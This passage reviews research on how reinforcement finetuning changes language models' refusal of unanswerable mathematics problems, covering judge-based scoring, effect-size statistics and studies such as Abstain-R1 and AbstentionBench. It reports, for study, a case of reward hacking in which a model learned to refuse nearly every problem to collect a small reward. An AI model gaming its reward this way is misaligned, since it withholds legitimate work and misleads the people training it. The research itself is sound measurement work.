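
Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct twice on GSM8K, changing only the random seed, with a penalty for wrong answers too small to make refusing worthwhile. The model refused 2% of 500 held-out solvable problems before training, 1% after one run and 3% after the other. The comparison is rough, because it involves a different model and solvable problems, but it suggests that a fall of one or two points in a single run could be due to chance. A fall of 22 points is much harder to attribute to chance, and so is a change in the same direction across four models.

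### Model size and later evidence

The experiment cannot show how the effect changes with model size. Three of the four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The only smaller one is also a base model specialised in mathematics, and its replies were limited to 3,000 tokens, against 8,000 for the others, so any difference between it and the larger models could come from any of these features. After training, the 7B base model and the 8B Llama model had the lowest average refusal rates, but all four averages were so close to zero that a trend would be hard to detect.

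Larger models might refuse more at the start, which would leave more room for refusal to fall. But they might also be better at noticing that a condition is missing, and keep noticing it as they train. Shi and colleagues tested no model above 8B, and all four checkpoints date from 2024, so their percentages are a poor guide to the behaviour of the much larger models that companies now offer.

There seems to be no direct replication of the four-model comparison on newer checkpoints. The closest is a control experiment in *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trained a 3B model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. According to PaperNotes' summary of the paper, also titled *Abstain-R1*, a version trained without any unanswerable questions refused 4.4% of them, against 9.4% for the original model and 68.1% for the fully trained one. It also answered 67.5% of the answerable questions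 correctly, ten percentage points more than the fully trained model.

That is a 53% relative drop but only 5 points in absolute terms, again from a low start. The version without unanswerable questions also seems to have kept an initial stage of supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, so reinforcement finetuning may have caused only part of the drop. At 3 billion parameters, the model is also within the size range that Shi and colleagues had already covered.

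A similar effect appears in work on tools, the external programs a model can call. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues tested models on tasks where no tool was available or the only ones available were irrelevant. As reinforcement learning progressively strengthened a model's reasoning, the model hallucinated tools more often. This makes it more plausible that such training can weaken a model's response to missing resources in general. It doesn't help estimate how much refusal falls on mathematics problems, because declining to call a tool and refusing an unanswerable problem are different behaviours and are scored differently.

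## Scoring refusals and calculating the size of the drop

To calculate a refusal rate, researchers must decide which replies count as refusals. Some search each reply for a fixed phrase, and others ask a second language model, usually called a judge, to read it. The two methods can disagree, which matters a lot if training changes how a model writes.

### Which replies count as refusals

The exact-match rule of Shi and colleagues, which accepts only "I don't know." in the answer box, takes little compute and always scores the same reply the same way. But it misses refusals worded any other way, so a reply to the blackboard problem with "not enough information" in the box gets the same score as one with 37. Taken literally, the rule would also reject "I don't know" without the full stop.

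AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al.) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its judge. The judge receives the question, the reply, any reference answers and a label stating whether the model should abstain, and it outputs "yes" or "no". Its instructions define abstention broadly, so an answer with enough caveats can qualify. The judge should therefore count "not enough information" as abstention. It would probably also count "assuming the list starts at 1, the erased number is 7", which gives an answer and so isn't a refusal in the sense used here. The broad definition is defensible, since a reader who sees the assumption can check it, but it counts some answers as abstentions.

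In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) had their judge decide only whether the solver treated the problem as solvable, based on the solver's final position. The judge must ignore whether the problem really is solvable. Any attempt at an answer, even an incomplete one, counts as treating it as solvable.

The table gives the verdict that each scorer's instructions imply for some possible replies to the blackboard problem.

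| End of the reply | Exact match | AbstentionBench judge | Judge of Xiros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." in the box, with the missing premise named | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| "Not enough information" in the box | Answer | Refusal | Refusal |
| 7 in the box, "assuming the list starts at 1" | Answer | Probably refusal | Answer |
| 37 in the box, after doubts in the reasoning only | Answer | Answer | Answer |

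The last row describes a common failure. Kirichenko and colleagues show an example from s1.1, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The question was how fast the top of a sliding ladder moves, but the ladder's length and all other context had been removed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the length was missing. It tried several lengths anyway, then answered $6\sqrt{2}$, one of the multiple-choice options.

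That reply counts as an answer, regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning. When the researchers gave their judge the reasoning as well as the final reply, it found more abstentions on unanswerable questions, but its precision fell, meaning a larger share of the abstentions it found were on answerable questions. Precision fell most for s1.1, whose training encourages it to second-guess itself. A judge that reads the reasoning could therefore report more refusals after training just because the model now writes longer reasoning.

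### A judge that is right 88% of the time

To check their judge, Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand, used half to refine the judge and tested it on the other half. The judge's labels matched the human labels on 88% of the roughly 150 test replies, with a sampling error alone of about 5 percentage points either way. The replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and were to general questions, not mathematics problems, so the judge's accuracy on a model just finetuned on mathematics could be quite different.

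Judges with similar overall accuracy can also make different kinds of errors, so they could give different refusal rates for the same replies. The chosen judge recognized 83% of the true abstentions, and 86% of its abstention labels were correct. GPT-4o, tested as an alternative, had almost the same accuracy (89%) but recognized only 77% of the true abstentions, and 96% of its abstention labels were correct.

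Xiros and colleagues report much better agreement. On 100 mathematical replies, their judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 with each of two human annotators, which probably means it disagreed with each of them on two or three replies. The annotators had a kappa of 0.96 with each other. Deciding whether a solver gave up is easier than deciding whether a caveat is strong enough to count.

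Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for how such errors affect a measured rate. Let $\theta$ be the true refusal rate, $q_1$ the share of refusals that the judge recognizes, and $q_0$ the share of other replies that it correctly leaves out. On average, the judge reports

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

For the AbstentionBench judge, $q_1$ is 0.83, and its three published figures imply a $q_0$ of about 0.91. If those values held for mathematics, a model that never refused would still be scored as refusing 9% of the time, and a true fall in the refusal rate from 30% to 8% would appear as a fall from 31% to 15%. The absolute drop would shrink from 22 points to 16, and the relative drop from 73% to 52%.

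A judge whose error rates stay constant makes a drop look smaller. But if training changes the model's style, the error rates can change too, and the judge can then report a drop even when the true refusal rate hasn't changed. Suppose a model truly refuses 10% of unanswerable problems both before and after training, and the judge recognizes 83% of those refusals each time. Before training, the model adds caveats to many of its answers, and the judge mistakes 20% of its answers for refusals. Training on boxed numbers makes the model terser, and the judge now mistakes only 5%. The measured refusal rate falls from 26% to 13%.

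Lee and colleagues correct for a judge's errors by estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ from replies that people have labelled, then solving the formula for $\theta$:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

But using one pair of estimates for both checkpoints would increase the error in the invented example. With 0.91 and 0.83, the formula divides the false drop of 13.5 points by 0.74, which raises it to 18.

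Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in real data that a judge's errors can reverse the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but one judge's raw verdicts put the more accurate model 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points. Fiedler advises estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model. To measure a drop in refusals, that means labelling some replies from the starting checkpoint and some from the trained one.

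Exact matching has a similar weakness. If a model switches from "I don't know." to "insufficient information", its measured refusal rate falls even though it still refuses. Scoring the saved replies again with another method would reveal this. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) did this for correct answers in mathematics, and its five scorers agreed on each trained model's improvement to within 1.1 points. Scorers would probably agree less on refusals, which have no reference answer and can be worded in many ways.

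### Three ways to express the same fall

The refusal rate that Shi and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 600 UMWP problems fell from 0.30 to 0.08. Writing $b$ for the rate before training and $a$ for the rate after it, there are three common measures of the change:

$$\text{absolute drop} = b - a = 0.30 - 0.08 = 22 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{b-a}{b} = \frac{0.22}{0.30} \approx 73\%$$

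$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{b/(1-b)}{a/(1-a)} = \frac{0.30/0.70}{0.08/0.92} \approx 4.9$$

The absolute drop is how many more unanswerable problems now get an answer, which here is 22 in every hundred. The relative drop is the net decrease in refusals divided by the original number of refusals. The odds of refusing are the number of refusals divided by the number of non-refusals, and here they fell by a factor of about 4.9.

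The percentage change depends on which outcome one counts. Refusals fell from 30% to 8%, a drop of 73%, while failures to refuse rose from 70% to 92%, an increase of 31%. Both percentages describe the same change, so a writer can choose the more dramatic one. Odds are less intuitive, but they change by a factor of 4.9 whichever outcome one counts.

Relative drops are especially uninformative when the final rate is close to zero. These invented models all end at 1%:

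| Before | After | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Odds fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4 points | 80% | 5 |
| 10% | 1% | 9 points | 90% | 11 |
| 20% | 1% | 19 points | 95% | 25 |
| 60% | 1% | 59 points | 98% | 149 |

The four models have similar relative drops, but before training the first refused hardly any of the problems and the last refused most of them. If all four had refused none after training, every relative drop would be 100% and every odds ratio would be infinite. The odds ratio distinguishes the models better than the relative drop does, but near a refusal rate of zero it depends on only a few replies.

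The relative drop is imprecise when it is calculated from rounded refusal rates. If refusals on the 246 SUM problems fall from 12 to 2, the drop is 83%, and if they fall from 12 to 3, it is 75%, but in both cases the rounded refusal rate falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

### How precise the 22 points are

Even with perfect scoring, a different sample of problems would give a somewhat different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error of a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For two rates measured separately, the approximate 95% interval for the difference is

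$$(b-a) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{n} + \frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If the refusal rate falls from 0.30 to 0.08 on 600 problems, the drop is 22 points, plus or minus about 4 (roughly 18 to 26). The corresponding calculations for ratios give a relative drop of about 64% to 80% and a fall in the odds of refusal by a factor of 3.5 to 6.9. With only 47 problems, the number of unsolvable competition problems in the test set from Peng and colleagues, the same two rates would give a drop of 22 points, plus or minus 15.

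That formula assumes two separate samples of problems. In a before-and-after test, however, both checkpoints answer the same problems, and a paired test uses this. McNemar's test looks only at the problems whose verdict changed. If training had no effect, a changed problem would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, as with a coin toss. Let $L$ be the number of problems refused only before training (refusals lost) and $G$ the number refused only after it (refusals gained). The test statistic is

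$$\frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The next table shows two invented results in which a model refuses 60 of 600 problems before training and 45 afterwards.

| | Few verdicts changed | Many verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Refused only before training | 20 | 50 |
| Refused only after training | 5 | 35 |
| Refused both times | 40 | 10 |
| Refused neither time | 535 | 505 |
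| McNemar's statistic | 9.0 | 2.6 |

In both columns, the unpaired interval is 2.5 ± 3.2 points, which includes zero. The paired test gives clear evidence of a fall when few verdicts changed, but not when many did. Someone who has only the two rates cannot tell these cases apart, so researchers need to save the verdict on every problem. Fetanat had not saved the judges' verdicts on individual programming problems, so could not calculate paired intervals for gains of about one point.

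Pairing would make little difference to the conclusion about Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two rates correspond to about 180 and 48 refusals, so $L-G$ is about 132 however much the two sets of refused problems overlap. Depending on the overlap, McNemar's statistic is between 76 and 132, and the paired interval extends 3 to 5 points on either side of the estimated drop.

Some verdicts would change even without training, because a model samples its replies and may refuse a problem on one attempt and answer it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Sampling several replies per problem reduces it, because the comparison then uses each problem's refusal rate before and after training instead of a single yes or no.

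Related problems cause the opposite error, an interval that is too narrow. Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases, and the same method would suit several spoiled versions of one mathematics problem. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, the 4-point margin would become 7 to 11 points, still far below 22.

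These calculations cover how the result could change if the same two checkpoints faced other problems or sampled their replies again, but not how it could vary between training runs. Fetanat trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times on mathematics with the same exact-match reward, changing only the random seed. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose by 33.0, 29.3 and 29.0 points. That 4-point spread is much larger than the 1.1-point difference between the scorers. Refusal rates may vary more or less than this, but a drop of 3 or 4 points from a single run is weak evidence about the training method, even if a paired test on the two checkpoints is highly significant.

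### Why false refusals belong beside the drop

A model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate, so researchers should report the false refusal rate too. Here are four invented models tested on 100 unanswerable and 100 solvable problems:

| Model | Unanswerable refused | Solvable refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 50 | 50 | 0 |
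| Refuses whenever a problem looks hard | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Refuses when it finds a flaw | 35 | 3 | 32 |

The last model ranks worst of the four on refusal rate alone, but it is the only one whose refusals would give a user much information about the problem. If training turned the model that refuses at random into the one that finds flaws, its refusal rate would drop by 15 points, and most people would call the change an improvement.

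Xiros and colleagues brought Qwen3-4B-Instruct close to blanket refusal by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushed it towards declaring problems unsolvable. When they didn't restrict where in a reply the vector applied, the strongest settings raised refusal of solvable problems from about 1% to between 60 and 80%. A test with only unsolvable problems would not have revealed these mistaken refusals.

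Accuracy on solvable problems is only a partial substitute for the false refusal rate, because it counts wrong answers and false refusals alike and can stay the same while one replaces the other. Precision, the share of refusals that are correct, depends on the mix of problems. ReliableMath has 1,102 unsolvable problems and 313 solvable ones, so a model that refused every problem would have a precision of 78%. On a test with equal numbers of each, its precision would be 50%. Its false refusal rate would be 100% on both tests, which makes that rate easier to compare across test sets.

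### Checklist for a reported drop

- **Both rates:** Look for the rates before and after training and the number of problems. A relative drop alone could mean 4 points or 59.
- **The scoring rule:** Check whether it accepts other wordings, counts answers under a stated assumption, or reads the reasoning.
- **The judge:** If a language model scored the replies, look for human checks on mathematical replies from both checkpoints.
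- **False refusals:** Compare them before and after training.
- **The interval:** It should pair the verdicts on each problem and group variants of the same original.
- **Training runs:** With only one run, treat a drop of a few points as provisional.

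## What the trained model is compared with

Whether refusal appears to fall or rise can depend on which earlier model the trained model is compared with. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1. The finished 8B model refused 51% of the questions it should have refused, down from 53% just before reinforcement finetuning. Comparing it with the Llama base model would instead show a rise of 7 percentage points, because that comparison includes the effects of two other kinds of training that came before reinforcement finetuning.

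Researchers have used four kinds of comparison, listed here from the most informative about reinforcement finetuning to the least.

| Compared with | What differs besides the finetuning run | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint just before the run | Only chance in training and testing | The effect of that run |
| A second run on other data | The training data | The effect of the data, and the drop only if someone also tested the shared starting point |
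| The parent of a reasoning model | Every kind of training since the parent, and often the test procedure | The effect of the whole recipe |
| Other finished models | Almost everything | How often each model refuses now |

### One stage earlier

The experiment by Shi and colleagues on four models and the test of Tülu 3 both belong in the top row. Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The first stage is supervised finetuning. Next is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one. The last is reinforcement finetuning, which uses PPO on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program can check. The table gives averages over the 20 datasets in AbstentionBench.

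| Checkpoint | Refusal, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Refusal, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised finetuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement finetuning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

In the last stage, refusal fell by 2 points at 8B (about 4% in relative terms) and 1 point at 70B (about 1.5%). Because of rounding, the 70B drop could be almost 0 or almost 2 points. The judge's errors probably make the fall look smaller than it was, but if they stayed constant, correcting for them would add less than a point. Both sizes moved in the same direction, which is mildly reassuring, but a slight change in how the models phrase their answers could have changed the judge's results by this much.

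These averages could hide a larger drop on mathematics, since only three of the 20 datasets are mathematical. If every dataset has equal weight and refusal changed on those three alone, a 2-point fall in the average would mean a fall of about 13 points on mathematics. The last stage also barely improved accuracy, which rose by one point at 8B and not at all at 70B. A longer run that improved the models more might also have reduced refusals more.

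A bigger change came earlier in training, during supervised finetuning. Kirichenko and colleagues group their questions by the reason for refusing, and all three mathematics sets are in the group where the context lacks a necessary detail. Supervised finetuning sharply reduced refusal on that group, and the later stages did not bring it back to the base model's level. They show these changes in charts, without printed values, and suggest that the training data may have contained too few prompts of this kind.

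On questions with missing details, a researcher who compared the trained model with the base model would find a substantial drop in refusals and could wrongly attribute all of it to reinforcement finetuning. *When Silence Is Golden*, a 2026 study of questions about dates and periods, found that supervised finetuning made models overconfident and that reinforcement learning carried similar risks.

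Supervised and preference training don't have to lower refusal overall. Meta gave its Llama 3.1 Instruct models several rounds of both, and they refused 66% at 8B and 64% at 70B, far more than the base models. Tülu 3's gains before the last stage are partly an artefact of its training data, which included examples from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline. AbstentionBench uses other items from the same collection. The small fall in the last stage might then be partly a loss of what the model had recently learned from very similar examples.

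### A second run without unanswerable problems

*Abstain-R1* uses a different design. Researchers at the University of Minnesota trained several versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, leaving out one part of the training at a time. The full version began with supervised finetuning on about 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, roughly half of them unanswerable. The replies in the unanswerable examples are refusals followed by a request for the missing information or an explanation of what is wrong with the question. The researchers then ran 100 steps of GRPO on problems from SUM, about 30% of them unanswerable.

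The reward differs from the usual 0/1 rule. Every reply in the right format earns 1 point. On a solvable problem, a correct answer earns another point, a wrong answer earns nothing more, and "I don't know" loses a point. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 if a separate 3B model judges that the explanation matches a reference.

The penalty for refusing solvable problems was a response to an early failure. According to the project page for *Abstain-R1*, the model discovered that it could collect the 0.3 points by always refusing, and its refusal rate reached nearly 100%. The published comparison includes versions with no penalty and with half the penalty:

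| Version | Solvable: correct | Solvable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and correctly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Supervised finetuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement finetuning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No unanswerable data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
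| No penalty for refusing solvable problems | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Half the penalty | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Full version | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The full version's refusal rate is almost 64 points higher than that of the version without unanswerable data. This gap measures the effect of the data, not how far refusal fell during reinforcement finetuning, because the full version learned most of its refusals during training. Calculating the fall requires the refusal rate of the version without unanswerable data just before its reinforcement finetuning.

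That rate depends on whether the researchers removed the unanswerable problems only from reinforcement finetuning or also from supervised finetuning, which *Abstain-R1* does not specify. If they removed them only from reinforcement finetuning, this version started from the supervised checkpoint in the table, and its refusal rate fell from 51.9% to 4.4%, a drop of 47.5 points, or 92%. If they removed them from both stages, it started from a checkpoint that does not appear in the results. The only drop that could be calculated would then be the 5-point fall from the original model, which would combine the effects of both stages.

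The explanations suggest that the supervised stage kept its unanswerable examples. When the version without unanswerable data refused, it explained the flaw correctly about 70% of the time (3.1 out of 4.4), compared with 71% for the supervised checkpoint, 13% for the version with only reinforcement finetuning, and 6% for the original model. It is hard to see how else a 3B model would have learned to explain flaws this well. However, the 70% is based on only about 65 refusals, and the problems this version still refused may have had the most obvious flaws.

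If this reading is right, the run is a before-and-after comparison, and its drop in refusal is more than twice the 22 points that Shi and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP. False refusals also fell, from 17.3% to 0.5%, while accuracy on solvable problems rose from 55.4% to 67.5%. But accuracy on the solvable problems that the model answered barely changed, from 67.0% to 67.8%, so most of the improvement could have come from attempting problems it used to refuse.

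Before the run, the model refused unanswerable problems 35 percentage points more often than solvable ones, and afterwards the difference was 4 points. The model had therefore lost both a general tendency to refuse and a real, though imperfect, ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart.

However, 47.5 points would be a poor estimate for ordinary mathematics training, mainly because of the penalty for refusing. In the earlier example of eight replies, the 0/1 rule gives the refusal and each wrong answer the same advantage, −0.77. If a refusal scores −1 instead of 0, its advantage falls to −1.89, while each wrong answer gets only −0.38.

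The two rules differ more on a problem that the model cannot solve. If seven replies are wrong answers and one is a refusal, the 0/1 rule gives all eight an advantage of zero. With the penalty, each wrong answer gets +0.38 and the refusal gets −2.65, so training encourages wrong answers over refusals. If the version without unanswerable data kept the penalty, this probably explains some of its steep fall.

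The starting rate may also be slightly too high. The researchers saved the supervised model after each of ten passes through the data and kept the version that scored best on the SUM part of their own test. The highest of ten scores tends to include some luck, which a later measurement would not repeat.

The test's eight subject areas also include medicine, ethics and reading comprehension, and the results for each area imply that only about a third of the unanswerable items are mathematics. The original model refused 6.4% of the unanswerable mathematics items, and the full version refused 68.6%. *Abstain-R1* does not give results by subject for the supervised checkpoint or the version without unanswerable data, so the size of the fall in refusal on mathematics is unknown.

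The totals set a minimum for the fall in the other subjects. Even if the supervised checkpoint refused every unanswerable mathematics problem, it must have refused nearly 30% of the rest to reach 51.9% overall. The version trained without unanswerable data refused at most about 6.5% of the rest, even if it refused no mathematics problems. If both started from the same supervised model, reinforcement finetuning on mathematics alone lowered refusal on other subjects by more than 20 percentage points. That would be much stronger evidence of spillover than the small average changes in Tülu 3.

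### A reasoning model and its parent

Kirichenko and colleagues' better-known result is that reasoning finetuning lowers abstention by 24% on average. They compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models that other developers had made them from.

| Reasoning model | Parent | Parent's refusal rate | Reasoning model's refusal rate | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
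| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 46% | 20 points | 30% |
| s1.1 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71% | 43% | 28 points | 39% |

The 24% matches the average fall in percentage points, while the average relative drop is about 35%. Refusal also fell on the mathematics and science datasets, where a reasoning model might be expected to be best at noticing missing information. Average accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 points for the Llama model and 5 points for s1.1.

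Both reasoning models with these large drops were trained by supervised finetuning on reasoning traces (written-out solutions) from DeepSeek-R1, so reinforcement finetuning did not directly cause the drops. For s1.1, a thousand traces were enough. DeepSeek-AI had trained R1 with reinforcement learning, and the two models may have copied behavior that R1 learned that way. But imitating long solutions that always end in an answer could lower refusal regardless of R1's own behavior, and the comparison cannot distinguish these explanations. AbstentionBench's largest drops therefore come from models that were not reinforcement finetuned from their parent models, while the Tülu 3 models, which were, lost only a point or two in that stage.

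The test procedure also differed. Kirichenko and colleagues let the reasoning models reason for up to about 4,000 tokens before making them give a final answer, whereas the parents replied directly. When they raised the limit for s1.1 in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy improved, but refusal of UMWP problems fell and refusal on GSM8K-Abstain did not improve. The model's weights were the same at every limit, so part of the gap between s1.1 and its parent may come from how long s1.1 reasons during the test. However, changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

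A comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 has a similar weakness, because V3 is not the checkpoint R1 started from. In the mathematics part of the test from *Abstain-R1*, V3 refused 62.4% of unanswerable problems and R1 refused 55.0%, while both refused 1% or less of the solvable ones. DeepSeek-AI trained both from the same base model and used reinforcement learning on R1, but V3 had its own supervised and reinforcement training. The 7-point difference fits the idea that reasoning training lowers refusal, but it could equally come from the training that only V3 received.

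### Finished models on their own

Tests of finished models cover much newer and larger systems than the before-and-after experiments. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 99 flawed problems. The flaws are accidental. Mathematicians submitted the problems for a difficult new benchmark, and reviewers rejected them for contradictions, missing assumptions or the lack of a unique answer. The problems therefore avoid the artificial feel of those made by deleting a premise. A bare "I don't know" scores zero, because the model must name the flaw.

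Each model made three attempts at every problem. The table compares the average share of flaws identified with the average accuracy on 340 valid problems, mostly at graduate or research level.

| Model | Flaws identified | Valid problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.8% | 11.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.1% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 41.4% | 30.4% |
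| GPT-5-Mini | 41.1% | 18.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 35.4% | 18.4% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 30.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 27.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 26.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-thinking-2507 | 2.7% | 8.0% |

With only 99 problems, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so the order of the first six models means little. The gap between GLM-5 and the Qwen3 model is far too large to be due to chance. But Son and colleagues did not test earlier checkpoints of these models, so the results can't show whether reinforcement finetuning lowered either score. GLM-5 could have scored above 49.5% before that stage, and the Qwen3 model might already have identified almost no flaws.

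Another finished model would not be a useful substitute for the missing checkpoint. Son and colleagues also tested smaller Qwen3 models and measured the share of flaws each identified in at least one of three attempts. The share was 11% at 0.6 billion parameters, 5% at 8 billion, 28% at 32 billion and 5% at 235 billion. Using the 32B model as the baseline for the 235B model would show a drop of 23 points, although neither model is an earlier stage of the other. Test settings also affect the score. On the same measure, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 61% to 53% when Son and colleagues raised its reasoning effort, with no further training.

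Results from finished models can still show that reinforcement learning does not always bring refusal close to zero. The small models that Shi and colleagues trained only on solvable problems refused at most 2% of the SUM problems. On the same kind of problems, however, the project page for *Abstain-R1* reports refusal rates of 50.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 45.1% for a DeepSeek reasoning model. Their developers may have included unanswerable problems in training, or the models may have been good enough before reinforcement learning to keep detecting flaws in problems after it.

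The eleven models that Son and colleagues tested date from 2025 and early 2026. Most of their developers have since released stronger models, so the finding that no model identified more than half of the flaws may no longer hold. For most of the tested models, only the developer has the earlier checkpoint needed to measure a change.

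## When solvable-only training raises refusal, and when a penalty removes it

Training only on solvable problems sometimes raises refusal. Peng and colleagues gave three small reasoning models this kind of training. Afterwards, the two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family correctly labelled more problems "unsolvable", while a distilled Llama model almost stopped doing so. When the training also penalized using that label on solvable problems, the smaller Qwen3 model almost stopped using it too.

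These runs were ablations of a larger method called UnsolvableRL. They were shorter and left out one or more of its ingredients. The full method uses GRPO, with 12 replies per problem and no drift penalty, on logic puzzles and some AIME problems. The prompt tells the model to put "unsolvable" in the box if it believes the problem has no solution, and "Beyond my capabilities" if it is still confused after long reasoning and likely to be wrong.

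| Training problem | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Solvable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Solvable | "Unsolvable" | −0.5, or 0 in runs without the penalty |
| Unsolvable | "Unsolvable" | 1 |
| Unsolvable | Any answer | 0 |
| Any | "Beyond my capabilities" | Proportional to $\tau - \beta$ |

In the last row, $\beta$ is the share of the 12 replies that are correct, and $\tau$ is a target that rises from 0.4 to 1 over 400 steps. Admitting difficulty therefore earns a positive reward when $\beta$ is below $\tau$ and a negative one when $\beta$ is above it.

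Each ablation lasted 120 steps, which for the 4B model meant about 20,000 replies, a tenth of the number in each run by Shi and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of unsolvable test problems that each model labelled "unsolvable". The overall figure is the plain average across seven datasets, six of which are logic puzzles.

| Starting model | Test | Before training | Solvable-only, no penalty | Solvable-only, with penalty |
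|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME | 14.8 | 24.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Overall | 38.8 | 62.6 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME | 21.2 | 24.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Overall | 41.7 | 68.8 | 4.2 |
| Distilled Llama3-8B | AIME | 39.4 | 9.6 | not reported |
| Distilled Llama3-8B | Overall | 34.6 | 4.1 | not reported |

The AIME test has only 47 unsolvable problems. If each problem counted as one independent reply, the 95% margin on a before-and-after difference would be about 16 points. The true margins should be narrower, because the models answered the same problems each time and made eight attempts at each. But the AIME rises in the Qwen3 models amount to only about 4 and 1.5 problems, and could be chance. Llama's 30-point fall is too large to be chance, and so are the overall rises of 24 and 27 points in the Qwen3 models, although those rises come mostly from puzzles. However, Peng and colleagues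 ran each of their main experiments only once.

These figures are from the January 2026 version of the paper. Another version has higher AIME rates for Qwen3-4B, at 25.3% before training, 34.6% after solvable-only training and 18.4% with the penalty. The overall rates differ by a seventh as much, as expected if only the AIME part had changed. In both versions, the rates rise after solvable-only training and fall with the penalty.

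### A reward for giving up

The solvable-only runs probably still rewarded the model for admitting difficulty, whereas the ordinary 0/1 reward gives nothing for any kind of refusal. Peng and colleagues describe removing the unsolvable problems and the penalty, but not this reward. The replies also suggest that it remained. A 0/1 reward would never favour "Beyond my capabilities" over a wrong answer, yet in the run without the penalty that response rose from 3% to 11% of Qwen3-1.7B's replies across the whole test, and from 0% to 4% on AIME.

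If 3 of 12 replies to a problem are right, $\beta$ is 0.25. At the initial target of 0.4, admitting difficulty earns more than a wrong answer. Rewarding the model for admitting difficulty might also make it more willing to label problems "unsolvable", so the rise in those labels cannot be attributed to solvable problems alone.

The scoring also differs from earlier experiments. Answering "beyond my capabilities" to an unsolvable problem counts as a miss, whereas Shi and colleagues used a single phrase for both unsolvable problems and problems beyond the model's ability. Counting both labels as refusals could only make the rise in Qwen3-1.7B's refusals larger, unless all the extra admissions of inability were on solvable problems. It might also make Llama's fall smaller, if Llama had partly switched from one label to the other.

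### Why a penalty works faster than a zero

A reward of 0 treats a refusal like any other failure, while a penalty makes it the worst reply available. The earlier group of eight replies had 3 right answers, 4 wrong answers and 1 refusal. Here are the advantages under the standard GRPO formula if the refusal loses points:

| Reward for the refusal | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
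| 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| −0.5 | +1.24 | −0.56 | −1.46 |
| −1 | +1.13 | −0.38 | −1.89 |
| −2 | +0.94 | −0.13 | −2.29 |

The penalty makes training discourage refusals more and wrong answers less. If no reply in the group is right, a penalty of any size makes training favour wrong answers over the refusal, as in the earlier example for *Abstain-R1*.

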